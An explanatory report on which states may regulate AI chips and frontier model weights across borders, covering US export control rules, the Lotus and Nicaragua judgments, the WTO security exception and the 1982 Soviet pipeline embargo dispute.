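# State jurisdiction over frontier AI model weights and computing power across borders

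## Weights, chips and the limits of a state's authority

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at any given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models on large numbers of specialised chips, and people in most countries use them over the internet. Governments want to influence who obtains the models and the chips, for military, trade and public safety reasons. But the developer, the chips, the file that holds the model and the user can each be in a different country, and international law mostly confines a state's power to compel to its own territory. The United States nonetheless regulates the use of American chips in foreign data centres, the European Union applies its AI Act to models from outside Europe, and China forbids companies from complying with some foreign rules. These claims overlap, and most of the law on overlapping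 claims is far older than AI.

### Weights and chips

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They help determine the model's output for a given input, according to a briefing on the first US control on weights (Mondaq, 2025). Developers store weights as files. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model and train it further without the developer's help or knowledge.

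AI chips do many simple multiplications at once, as both training and running a model require. The US company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. A recent US rule is triggered when the TPPs of a group of chips add up to 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to a calculation by the news site TechCrunch, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

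### Four ways across a border

When chips cross a border as cargo, customs officers can inspect them in the country of export, any transit country and the country of arrival. Once the chips are abroad, the exporting state cannot retrieve them, though it can refuse the next shipment. Malaysia, a fast-growing location for data centres, requires no licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit for US chips to leave, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Even with physical goods, officials depend on documents. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that when Malaysia looked into alleged re-exports in November 2026, its trade minister said investigators would examine shipping manifests and customs declarations.

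A company can also rent chips in another country. Its engineers log in remotely, send data and programs to the machines, and receive the results, so no goods pass through customs. Before November 2026, US rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China and to companies with headquarters there, but those companies could rent the same chips in third countries, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. This happened on a large scale in Malaysia, where about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported by The Straits Times.

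The host state has the most physical control over rented chips because it can cut the power or seize the servers, but it may not know when to do so. In late November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators who supply only the building, power and cooling may know little about who uses the machines.

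Copying the weights is the hardest route to close. The state where the developer keeps the file can require the developer to guard it and forbid sending it abroad. But after a copy has left, the original is still in place, and there is no border at which to turn the copy back. Open weights can't be guarded at all, because the developer publishes them for anyone to download.

When a user queries a hosted model from another country, only the question and answer cross the border, while the weights and chips stay in the data centre. The state with authority over the company can order it to close accounts or switch off the service, which takes effect immediately for every customer who has given a true name and location. The user's own state can block the service's network address. People get round both measures by using a server or an intermediary company in a third country.

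### Making rules, judging cases, using force

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over persons, property and conduct. Lawyers divide it into the authority to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe), the authority of a state's courts to hear a case and bind the parties (jurisdiction to adjudicate), and the authority to compel compliance by arrest, search, seizure or closure (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may have one without the others. For example, the US government can write a rule that covers a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a US court may be able to hear a case against its operator if the operator does business in the United States. But US officers may not search the building unless Malaysia agrees.

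Rules for conduct abroad used to be rare. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, observed in 2006 that states had traditionally regulated mainly what lay within their territory, and that extraterritorial claims had become common as people moved more and multinational companies multiplied; its text appears in the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014). A state that makes such a claim normally points to a recognised ground. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, applied these grounds to data centres:

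- Territory: the conduct takes place on the state's soil.
- Effects: the conduct takes place elsewhere but has substantial effects on the state's soil. Richardson and colleagues treat this as part of the territorial ground.
- Nationality: the person or company belongs to the state, wherever it acts.
- Protection of the state: a foreigner abroad threatens the state's security or basic functions. Forging its currency is the textbook example.

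States' acceptance of these grounds has changed with practice. In a joint opinion, three judges of the International Court of Justice (2002), the UN's main court for disputes between states, saw a movement towards grounds other than territory. They noted that the United States embraced effects jurisdiction and that the European Union did so with qualifications. But they found that states in general had not approved of the American practice of hearing civil suits over human rights abuses that foreigners commit abroad, which is a very broad claim of jurisdiction.

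Lawyers still cite the Lotus judgment first on these questions. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The collier broke in two and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if it could show a rule of international law that permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute him unless a rule forbade it.

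In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey on the president's casting vote. It held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. But it also held that within its own territory, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to persons, property and acts abroad, unless a specific rule prohibits this. So Turkey could not have boarded a French ship in a French port to arrest Demons, but it could try him once he came ashore in Turkey.

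The permissive half of the ruling is much more open to doubt than its ban on using power on foreign soil. The Court also had a narrower reason for its decision, because the collision had its effects on a Turkish ship, which the Court likened to Turkish territory. The three judges of 2002 read the case as resting on that damage. In 1958, states reversed the outcome for collisions by treaty. Governments also regularly cite grounds such as nationality or protection, which they would hardly need to do if everything not forbidden were allowed.

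That ban follows from sovereignty, which Richardson and colleagues define as a state's supreme authority within its territorial boundaries. Since all states hold this authority equally, none is entitled to govern another. Under the principle of non-intervention, a state may persuade or criticize another, but may not coerce it in matters that sovereignty leaves it free to decide, such as its political or economic system. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that coercion is the essence of a forbidden intervention, but gave no general definition of coercion.

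### The vocabulary of US export control

American claims over chips abroad rest mainly on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that status covers everything inside the United States, even goods in transit, and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, commonly 25 per cent of their value, and, through the foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Published software and information are generally not subject to the EAR, which matters a good deal for open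 weights.

An item can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and still need no licence. Being subject to the EAR means only that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over the item. Whether a licence is required depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS defines the terms for events that can require a licence more broadly than everyday usage does.

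| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically | A dealer ships a server from California to Johor |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The buyer in Johor sells the server on to China |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The server stays in its rack but passes to another Malaysian company |
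| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A Malaysian engineer in California reads controlled chip designs |

The definition of in-country transfer includes a change of use, so an item can need permission even if it stays where it is. The deemed export rule also applies when nothing is shipped. If a foreign engineer reads controlled technical information, the law treats this as an export to the country of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Ordinary remote use of a chip does not easily fit the definition of a deemed export, because the customer receives the results of a computation but learns nothing about how the chip is made.

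A US export licence can carry conditions that bind people outside the United States. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, sellers seeking licences to export certain chips to China must keep shipments there to at most half the volume that goes to American customers. The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

The most common term for destinations is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and smaller states such as Cambodia and Nicaragua (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), but not Malaysia.

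### One chip in Johor

A server with US-made chips might sit in a data centre in Johor. A Malaysian company could own the building, a Singaporean company could run the server, and a company from Shanghai could rent it to train a model.

Malaysia has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the server is on its territory. It has its own export control law, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, and plans to make data centres disclose the US-controlled chips they hold. Singapore can regulate the company that runs the server, and China can regulate the customer, both on the basis of nationality.

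The American claim is harder to fit within the four usual grounds of jurisdiction. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 an operator may need a US licence to rent out chips above the 12 million TPP threshold, even if they were already installed. Yet no American takes part in the rental. A model trained in Johor might one day harm US security, but that effect is neither immediate nor certain. Protection of the state fits better, but if it covers the rental of general-purpose computers, it has few obvious limits. The EAR apply because of the chip's American origin, and none of the four grounds gives a state authority over a thing merely because of where it came from.

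China rejects the claim outright. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, long-arm jurisdiction and an interference in China's normal trade with other countries. Malaysia, where the rule takes effect, treats it as a condition of buying the chips. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," its trade minister told reporters, according to Malaysiakini. Such reactions have some legal weight. In the Lotus case, the judges counted it in Turkey's favour that they knew of no government that had protested against laws based on effects, whereas China has protested in the Johor case.

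Malaysia's cooperation also supplies the authority the United States lacks to apply its trade restrictions inside Malaysian data centres. On 24 November 2026 Washington put the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms on a trade blacklist, over suspicions that chips were reaching unauthorised users. Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators told not to host or serve the seven, as The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports. BIS's own regulations reflect this limit on US authority by requiring BIS officials abroad to act in keeping with the host country's laws as far as possible.

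Companies can face conflicting orders from different states. In May 2025 the United States issued guidance against using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who implemented the guidance or helped to implement it could be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. Under the EAR, complying with either the American rules or a foreign law does not excuse a breach of the other.

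### No sheriff above the states

Inside a country, a court would decide which order prevails and the police would enforce the decision. An international court can usually decide a dispute between countries only if they have agreed to let it. France and Turkey did so in 1926. Turkey declared in September that it had no objection to sending their dispute to The Hague, France consented four days later, and the two signed a special agreement in October. Neither the United States nor China gives the International Court of Justice general consent in advance.

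A judgment would bind the parties, but the Court has no means of enforcing it. According to a United Nations summary of a talk on compliance with the Court's decisions, this is because the international order is built on equal states that submit to law voluntarily. Under the UN Charter, the winning side may turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

Each state is left with the pressure it can apply by itself. The US Commerce Department has said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule with import restrictions and further blacklisting, The Vanguard USA reported. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Without an enforcer, any limit on states'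 claims to jurisdiction can therefore hold only while each government expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

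## The Nicaragua judgment: is withholding technology an intervention?

The leading judgment on non-intervention is *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on both armed and economic pressure by the United States. Its ruling on the economic pressure is the closest thing to a precedent for chip controls. From 1981 the United States financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 it mined Nicaraguan ports. It also stopped aid in April 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent in September 1983 and banned trade with the country on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua had sued in 1984, and the United States took no part in the rest of the case after losing an argument over jurisdiction.

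### What the Court decided

The Court treated non-intervention as customary law, which is unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It held that a forbidden intervention must be coercive and must concern a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its foreign policy. The Court found coercion most obvious where a state uses force, directly or by backing armed rebels. It left less obvious cases open because it defined only the parts of the principle that it needed to decide the dispute.

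The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that American support for the Contras met both conditions. Intent to coerce the Sandinistas on matters that were theirs to decide was enough, so the Court did not have to determine whether the United States wanted to overthrow them. It held that even funding the Contras was an intervention, although not a use of force.

The Court treated the economic measures differently. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of them were lawful on their own, but argued that together the measures amounted to a systematic intervention. In paragraph 245 the Court replied in one sentence, without giving reasons, that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the principle of non-intervention. The likely reason appears in a later passage, where the Court says that a state need not continue trading with another for longer than it sees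 fit, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation binds it.

The United States did have such an obligation under a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, in which the two countries promised freedom of commerce between them. Either side had to give a year's notice to end the treaty, but Washington gave notice on the day it declared the embargo. The International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke the treaty. It did not think the sugar cut was severe enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it regarded aid as largely voluntary. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, but the Court held that Washington could not be the sole judge of necessity. The Court saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, unchanged for four years, had become a threat in May 1985.

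The ruling had little effect on US policy. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case.

### Refusing, forbidding and demanding

Paragraph 245 weighs directly against a claim that the United States would be intervening in China if it refused to sell AI chips to Chinese companies or ordered American developers to close their models to Chinese users. The Court found that a total trade ban by a very large economy on a very small one did not breach the customary rule against intervention, and a chip ban covers only one class of goods.

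China could reply that chips matter more than sugar, since a country short of computing power may fall behind in fields from weapons to drug research. But that argument is about the size of the harm, and the Court asked whether a state had been coerced in its choices. A government that cannot buy chips can still choose its own AI policy, though the policy will be harder to carry out. Sovereignty also leaves the exporting state free to choose its trading partners.

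The Nicaragua judgment offers little guidance on a state that forbids companies in third countries to supply chips, because the 1985 embargo stopped trade between the United States and Nicaragua but left companies elsewhere free to trade with both. If Washington forbids a Malaysian company to rent a server in Johor to a customer from Shanghai, Malaysia may have a complaint of its own, because its companies' trade with China is part of Malaysian economic and foreign policy. If Malaysian law permits the rental and an American official prevents it by threatening to blacklist the company, the official has replaced Malaysian policy with American policy.

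Whether that is coercion depends a good deal on how Malaysia treats the American terms. Its government treats them as a condition of purchase, so it can hardly say that they were forced on it. The complaint is stronger where a company had already bought and installed its chips, because it can no longer avoid new terms by buying from someone else. A third country can also object that the rule exceeds the regulating state's jurisdiction to prescribe, an objection that does not require proof of coercion.

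Withholding technology comes closest to coercion in the ordinary sense when it is tied to a demand for a change of policy. A supplier state might tell a government that its data centres will get no more chips, or that its ministries will lose access to a hosted model, until it repeals a privacy law. The law is a matter for that government to decide, and the supplier is threatening harm in order to change the decision.

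Even so, the claim would be uncertain, because the measures against Nicaragua came with demands too. In April 1985, three weeks before the embargo, President Reagan reported to Congress that American policy had consistently sought changes in the Nicaraguan government's "policy and behavior". The Court quoted the report elsewhere in the judgment and still found no intervention in the economic measures. So withholding trade in the hope of a concession cannot be enough to constitute intervention.

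The answer might also depend on how closely the supplier's demand relates to the goods and how much the buyer depends on them. A condition that the buyer must not pass chips on to an embargoed army concerns the use of the chips, while a condition about privacy law uses the supply of chips to seek something unrelated. If a country's hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model, a threat to switch it off overnight may leave the government no real choice. The Court has never ruled on such a case. But it noted that the American law granting aid to Nicaragua had made the aid depend on the President's view of Nicaragua's conduct, and that Nicaragua must have known this. A government that signs up for a model on similar terms would have weaker grounds to complain when the supplier invokes them.

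None of these acts involves breaking into another country's systems. Sabotaging a data centre or stealing weights would be more like mining Nicaragua's ports than like the embargo.

### The case that economic pressure can coerce

The best argument against a broad reading of paragraph 245 relies on the Court's own evidence. To show that non-intervention was customary law, the Court relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970. That declaration forbids a state to use "economic, political or any other type of measures" to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. When the United States voted for a similar declaration in 1965, it called the text a statement of political intention and not of law, but the Court pointed out that it made no such remark in 1970. If the 1970 text is good evidence of the rule,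 it is hard to see why the rule should exclude economic coercion, and the Court's single sentence on the point gives no reasons.

Some legal scholars have tried to define coercion so that it can include economic pressure. Marko Milanovic, in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023), distinguishes coercion as extortion, where a state threatens or inflicts harm to extract a concession, from coercion as control, where it deprives another state of the ability to choose. A threat to cut off chips unless a government repeals a law looks like extortion. Switching off a model that a government depends on might amount to control. A refusal to sell with no demand attached fits neither description well.

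The European Union has put a similar idea into legislation. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows countermeasures when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The EU worked on it while China was blocking Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. European governments thus accept that economic pressure on them can be coercive.

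In 1974 the General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which repeats an earlier ban on economic coercion, by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany voted against. Developing countries have since sponsored many resolutions against unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. One series deals with economic pressure on developing countries. In 2019 about 120 states voted for it and about 50, mostly Western, abstained, while the United States and Israel voted against. Another series treats such measures as a human rights problem, and most Western states vote against it.

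The annual resolution on the American embargo against Cuba has had far wider support. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024, with the whole EU in favour, though it fell to 165 to 7 in 2025. The resolution is aimed particularly at American laws that apply to companies in other countries, which European governments also oppose for their own reasons. Many states that will not condemn an embargo in itself will therefore condemn one that binds their own companies. This supports the view that forbidding companies in third countries to supply a state is more open to challenge than refusing to sell to it.

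These votes have not settled the law. The resolutions are recommendations. They can be evidence of custom, but custom also requires states to behave accordingly, and many do not, including some that vote in favour, such as China. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion" over the November 2026 chip rule, Global Times reported, but China had used trade in much the same way against Lithuania.

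A rule can survive state practice that contradicts it. In the Nicaragua case, the Court concluded that the rule against intervention had survived because states that backed rebels abroad had not claimed a new legal right to do so. Governments that impose sanctions, by contrast, do claim a right to impose them. The United States has regularly told the General Assembly that every state may decide with whom it trades. The Assembly's resolutions also leave open how much pressure makes a measure coercive, so two governments can vote for the same text and still disagree about whether a particular measure is coercive.

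### The security exception in trade law

Customary international law leaves a state free to stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise, as the United States had promised Nicaragua in a 1956 treaty. Today the broadest such promises are made by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which include both the United States and China. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members from banning exports to one another or treating one member worse than the rest. On its face, a rule that stops the sale of chips to China but not to Japan breaks both commitments.

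Article XXI of the GATT provides a way out. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action falls under one of three headings:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods carried on directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

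*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) sets this text beside the matching exception in the WTO's agreement on services. The services exception matters for rented computing power. Its military heading is narrower, covering only services that provision a military establishment.

Lawyers have argued for decades about who decides whether a measure qualifies for an essential security exception. In the Nicaragua case, the Court contrasted the word "necessary" in the 1956 treaty with "considers necessary" in the GATT, which suggested that the GATT gives the state concerned more discretion. Nicaragua also challenged the embargo under the GATT in 1985, in a dispute that *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* includes as a case study. The United States agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel not examine the American security claim, so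 the dispute did not settle the question.

A WTO panel first ruled in 2019 on whether it could review a state's use of the security exception in Article XXI. From January 2016 Russia had forced Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan to go through Belarus, and it later barred some goods from crossing at all. Russia offered no defence on the trade rules themselves, but argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further once Russia had invoked Article XXI (WTO, 2019). The United States, a third party, said there were no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security. China accepted that the panel could review the claim but urged "extreme caution".

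The panel held that the three headings limit a member's discretion, which they could not do if each member decided for itself whether it met them. It found support in the drafting history, where the American delegate explained in 1947 that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security would "permit anything under the sun". So a panel must decide objectively whether there is an emergency in international relations, which means armed conflict or something close to it, such as a grave crisis or general instability around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. Once a case falls under a heading, the member may largely define its own security interests, provided it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection with them. Russia won on that basis, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

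Panels have applied the same approach since. The outcomes below follow Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*.

| Measure | Ruling on the exception | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit (2019) | Accepted | WTO members adopted the report without an appeal |
| Saudi Arabia's treatment of Qatari intellectual property (2020) | Accepted in part | The two states ended the dispute before adoption |
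| US tariffs on steel and aluminium (2022) | Rejected in four cases, one of them China's | The US appealed |
| US "Made in China" labels for Hong Kong goods (2022) | Rejected | The US appealed |

In the steel case that China brought, the panel found no war or other emergency to justify US duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium (WTO, 2022). The Hong Kong panel held that the security exception "is not entirely self-judging" (WTO, 2022). The United States has not accepted this. In its opening statement in the Hong Kong case, it argued that the exception is entirely self-judging and that it had held this view since it joined the GATT (USTR, 2022), a claim that is hard to reconcile with its delegate's remarks of 1947. After losing, it announced that it would keep the "Made in China" labels on Hong Kong goods (Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on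 Hong Kong goods*).

Chip controls might do better than steel tariffs before a panel. Washington says they keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces, so it could rely on the heading for military supply without proving an emergency. Under the 2019 approach, it would need to show a "close and genuine" relationship between the controls and that supply. This seems feasible for chips a weapons laboratory wants to buy, but it is harder for chips going to a video platform, unless a panel accepts that computing power in civilian hands is indirectly available to the army.

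### China's complaint and the missing appeal court

On 12 December 2022, two months after Washington introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips, China opened a WTO dispute, DS615, that could test this. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China invoked the GATT rules on export bans, equal treatment and the fair administration of trade rules, as well as the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. A US trade spokesman replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national security, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*.

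The case has not progressed since. China had requested consultations, the compulsory talks that come before a panel. In January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no panel. USTR's latest entries were two letters from February 2023 about requests by Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR again reserved its position that WTO dispute settlement does not extend to national security.

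China still uses the WTO for other disputes. It complained in March 2024 about American tax credits for clean energy, and in January 2026 a panel recommended that the United States withdraw them, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). It probably has practical reasons for not taking the chip case further. A panel might accept the American defence and find the controls lawful. A strict ruling could also be inconvenient for Beijing, which defends its own export controls on security grounds. Even a clear victory would have little effect, because the United States could appeal.

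An appeal now ends a WTO case without a result. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments to it. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and until they adopt it, the winner cannot get permission to retaliate with trade measures. The WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says that such a case "goes into the void", but she insists that the system as a whole still works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new disputes despite the paralysis.

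On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has counted 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). China, Brazil, the EU and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration in the meantime. The United States has not joined them, so if China won a ruling against the chip controls, the United States could still block it by appealing.

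## US claims over foreign-made goods, from the 1982 pipeline to AI weights

No international court has ruled on whether a state may control goods that foreigners make abroad with its technology. Governments have instead fought over the question directly, most openly in 1982, when Western European states ordered companies in their territory to defy an American embargo and the United States backed down. Part of that embargo was an early version of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States now applies to AI chips and extended to model weights in 2025.

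### The pipeline embargo

The Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe by 1984. The project relied partly on European equipment of American design. In December 1981, after Poland declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the Soviet Union with pipeline equipment. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that Western firms made under American licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982).

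The new regulations reached companies outside the United States in three ways:

- Nobody in a third country could re-export American oil and gas equipment without Washington's permission.
- Any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was, needed permission to send the Soviet Union even wholly foreign equipment.
- Nobody could send the Soviet Union products derived from American technical data, or goods from a plant based on such data, if the maker had certain ties to the United States, such as a licence that paid royalties to an American firm.

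The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, protested that August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) examined the possible grounds for US jurisdiction in turn. It argued that the United States could not rely on territory, because the conduct took place in Europe. It also rejected nationality as a ground, citing the International Court of Justice's Barcelona Traction judgment of 1970, which had identified a company's nationality mainly by its place of incorporation and its registered office. By that test, a French subsidiary of a Texan group was French.

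Some firms had no American owner and were linked to the United States only by goods or know-how. The European Community wrote that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that it knew of no rule of international law that let a state use them to claim authority over the people who held them abroad. It cited rulings from Hong Kong in 1953 and Antwerp in 1966 that US jurisdiction did not follow American goods after a ship had unloaded them in another country.

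The Community also disputed two other grounds for US jurisdiction. It pointed out that Washington had based the regulations on the foreign policy section of its export law, not the national security section, and so had not itself claimed that its security was at stake. It also argued that European sales to Siberia had no direct, foreseeable and substantial effects inside the United States.

Some European firms had promised in their licences to follow American export rules. The Community answered that a private contract cannot enlarge a state's jurisdiction, and that a company cannot give up its own state's right to object. It also reminded Washington that Congress had passed a law against foreign boycotts that tried to enlist American companies.

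### Orders to deliver

The protest did not change American policy, so governments gave their companies orders of their own. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets a minister forbid compliance with foreign trade measures that damage British interests. According to Hansard (1982), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the government made an order under the Act on 30 June 1982, and the trade minister, Peter Rees, called it "an essential legal preliminary". In August the government directed four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, not to comply with the embargo.

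In late August France used its power to requisition services and ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. A Soviet ship soon left Le Havre with three of them. Washington immediately cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. It later imposed similar bans on John Brown and on Italian and West German suppliers, but limited those later bans to oil and gas equipment.

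A Dutch court considered the embargo in a private lawsuit, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the French buyer had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver because of the embargo.

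On 17 September the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver by mid-October or pay 10,000 guilders a day. He rejected nationality as a ground for US jurisdiction because Sensor was Dutch, and protection of the state because the embargo served foreign policy goals. He also saw no direct effect on American territory when a non-American company exported non-American goods. This reasoning was narrower than the Community's, because it left open whether the United States could claim jurisdiction over American goods abroad.

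Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982) records that NATO foreign ministers agreed in October that the dispute needed to end as quickly as possible. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. He attributed this to an agreement with the allies on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied joining any such agreement.

The counter-orders probably mattered more than the legal arguments. A company that faces penalties from two governments tends to obey the one that can hurt it more, and a French or British order meant that a company could also be penalized for obeying Washington. The order also gave a subsidiary an excuse to offer its American parent. Because several governments acted at once, Washington could not isolate any one of them.

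The companies could also deliver. John Brown's turbines needed American rotors, but enough were already in Europe for the first shipments, and a French company held a licence to make more. Washington also weakened its position politically by continuing to sell grain to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up industrial orders. The Community complained that the 1980 grain embargo had at least let sellers honour existing contracts, whereas the pipeline rules might put some subcontractors out of business.

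The Europeans got the policy changed, but the United States never conceded that it lacked jurisdiction. In 1985 Congress limited when foreign policy controls could break existing contracts, but it left in place the US claims over foreign companies and foreign-made goods.

### Two tests for foreign-made goods

A product made in a foreign factory now falls under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it meets either of two tests. The de minimis test concerns what the product contains, and the foreign direct product rule concerns how the factory made it.

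The de minimis test compares the value of the controlled American content with the price of the whole product. American content is "controlled" if it would need a licence to travel to the same destination on its own:

*share = controlled US content ÷ price of the foreign product × 100*

Suppose a German company sells a measuring machine for €1 million. It contains €180,000 worth of American sensors that would need a licence for China, and €200,000 worth of American cables that would not. Only the sensors count, so the share that counts is 18 per cent. This is below the usual limit of 25 per cent, so this test does not make the machine subject to the EAR for a sale to China. If the sensors were worth €300,000, the share would be 30 per cent and the machine would be subject to the EAR. For Iran the limit is 10 per cent, so the machine would be covered even with €180,000 worth of sensors.

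For some foreign goods, no amount of American content is small enough to escape US controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule on data centres, a company cannot rely on the de minimis test for foreign products containing advanced American chips if it has reason to know that someone will use them in a restricted way.

A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts at all, which makes its de minimis share zero. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it. There are in fact several such rules, each for a particular combination of items, destinations, users and uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For advanced chips the analysis runs as follows:

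1. **Production.** The chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory that is. It is enough if a major piece of the factory's equipment is such a product.
2. **Item.** The chip must fall into a listed category. One category starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the figure for an Nvidia H100.
3. **Destination.** The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the chip is going to a place or company that the rule covers.
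4. **Licence.** If the first three conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR. Whether this particular sale needs a licence is then a separate question.

The first condition excludes few advanced chips, because leading factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American design software and production machines. The 1982 regulations also covered goods from plants based on American technical data, but only if the maker had given an assurance, paid royalties or accepted American rules by contract. The modern rule requires none of these and can cover a factory merely because it owns an American production machine.

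### From Huawei to advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) showed how far the rule could reach by using it against Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. BIS had put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from most American goods, but not from the processors that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made for it in Taiwan.

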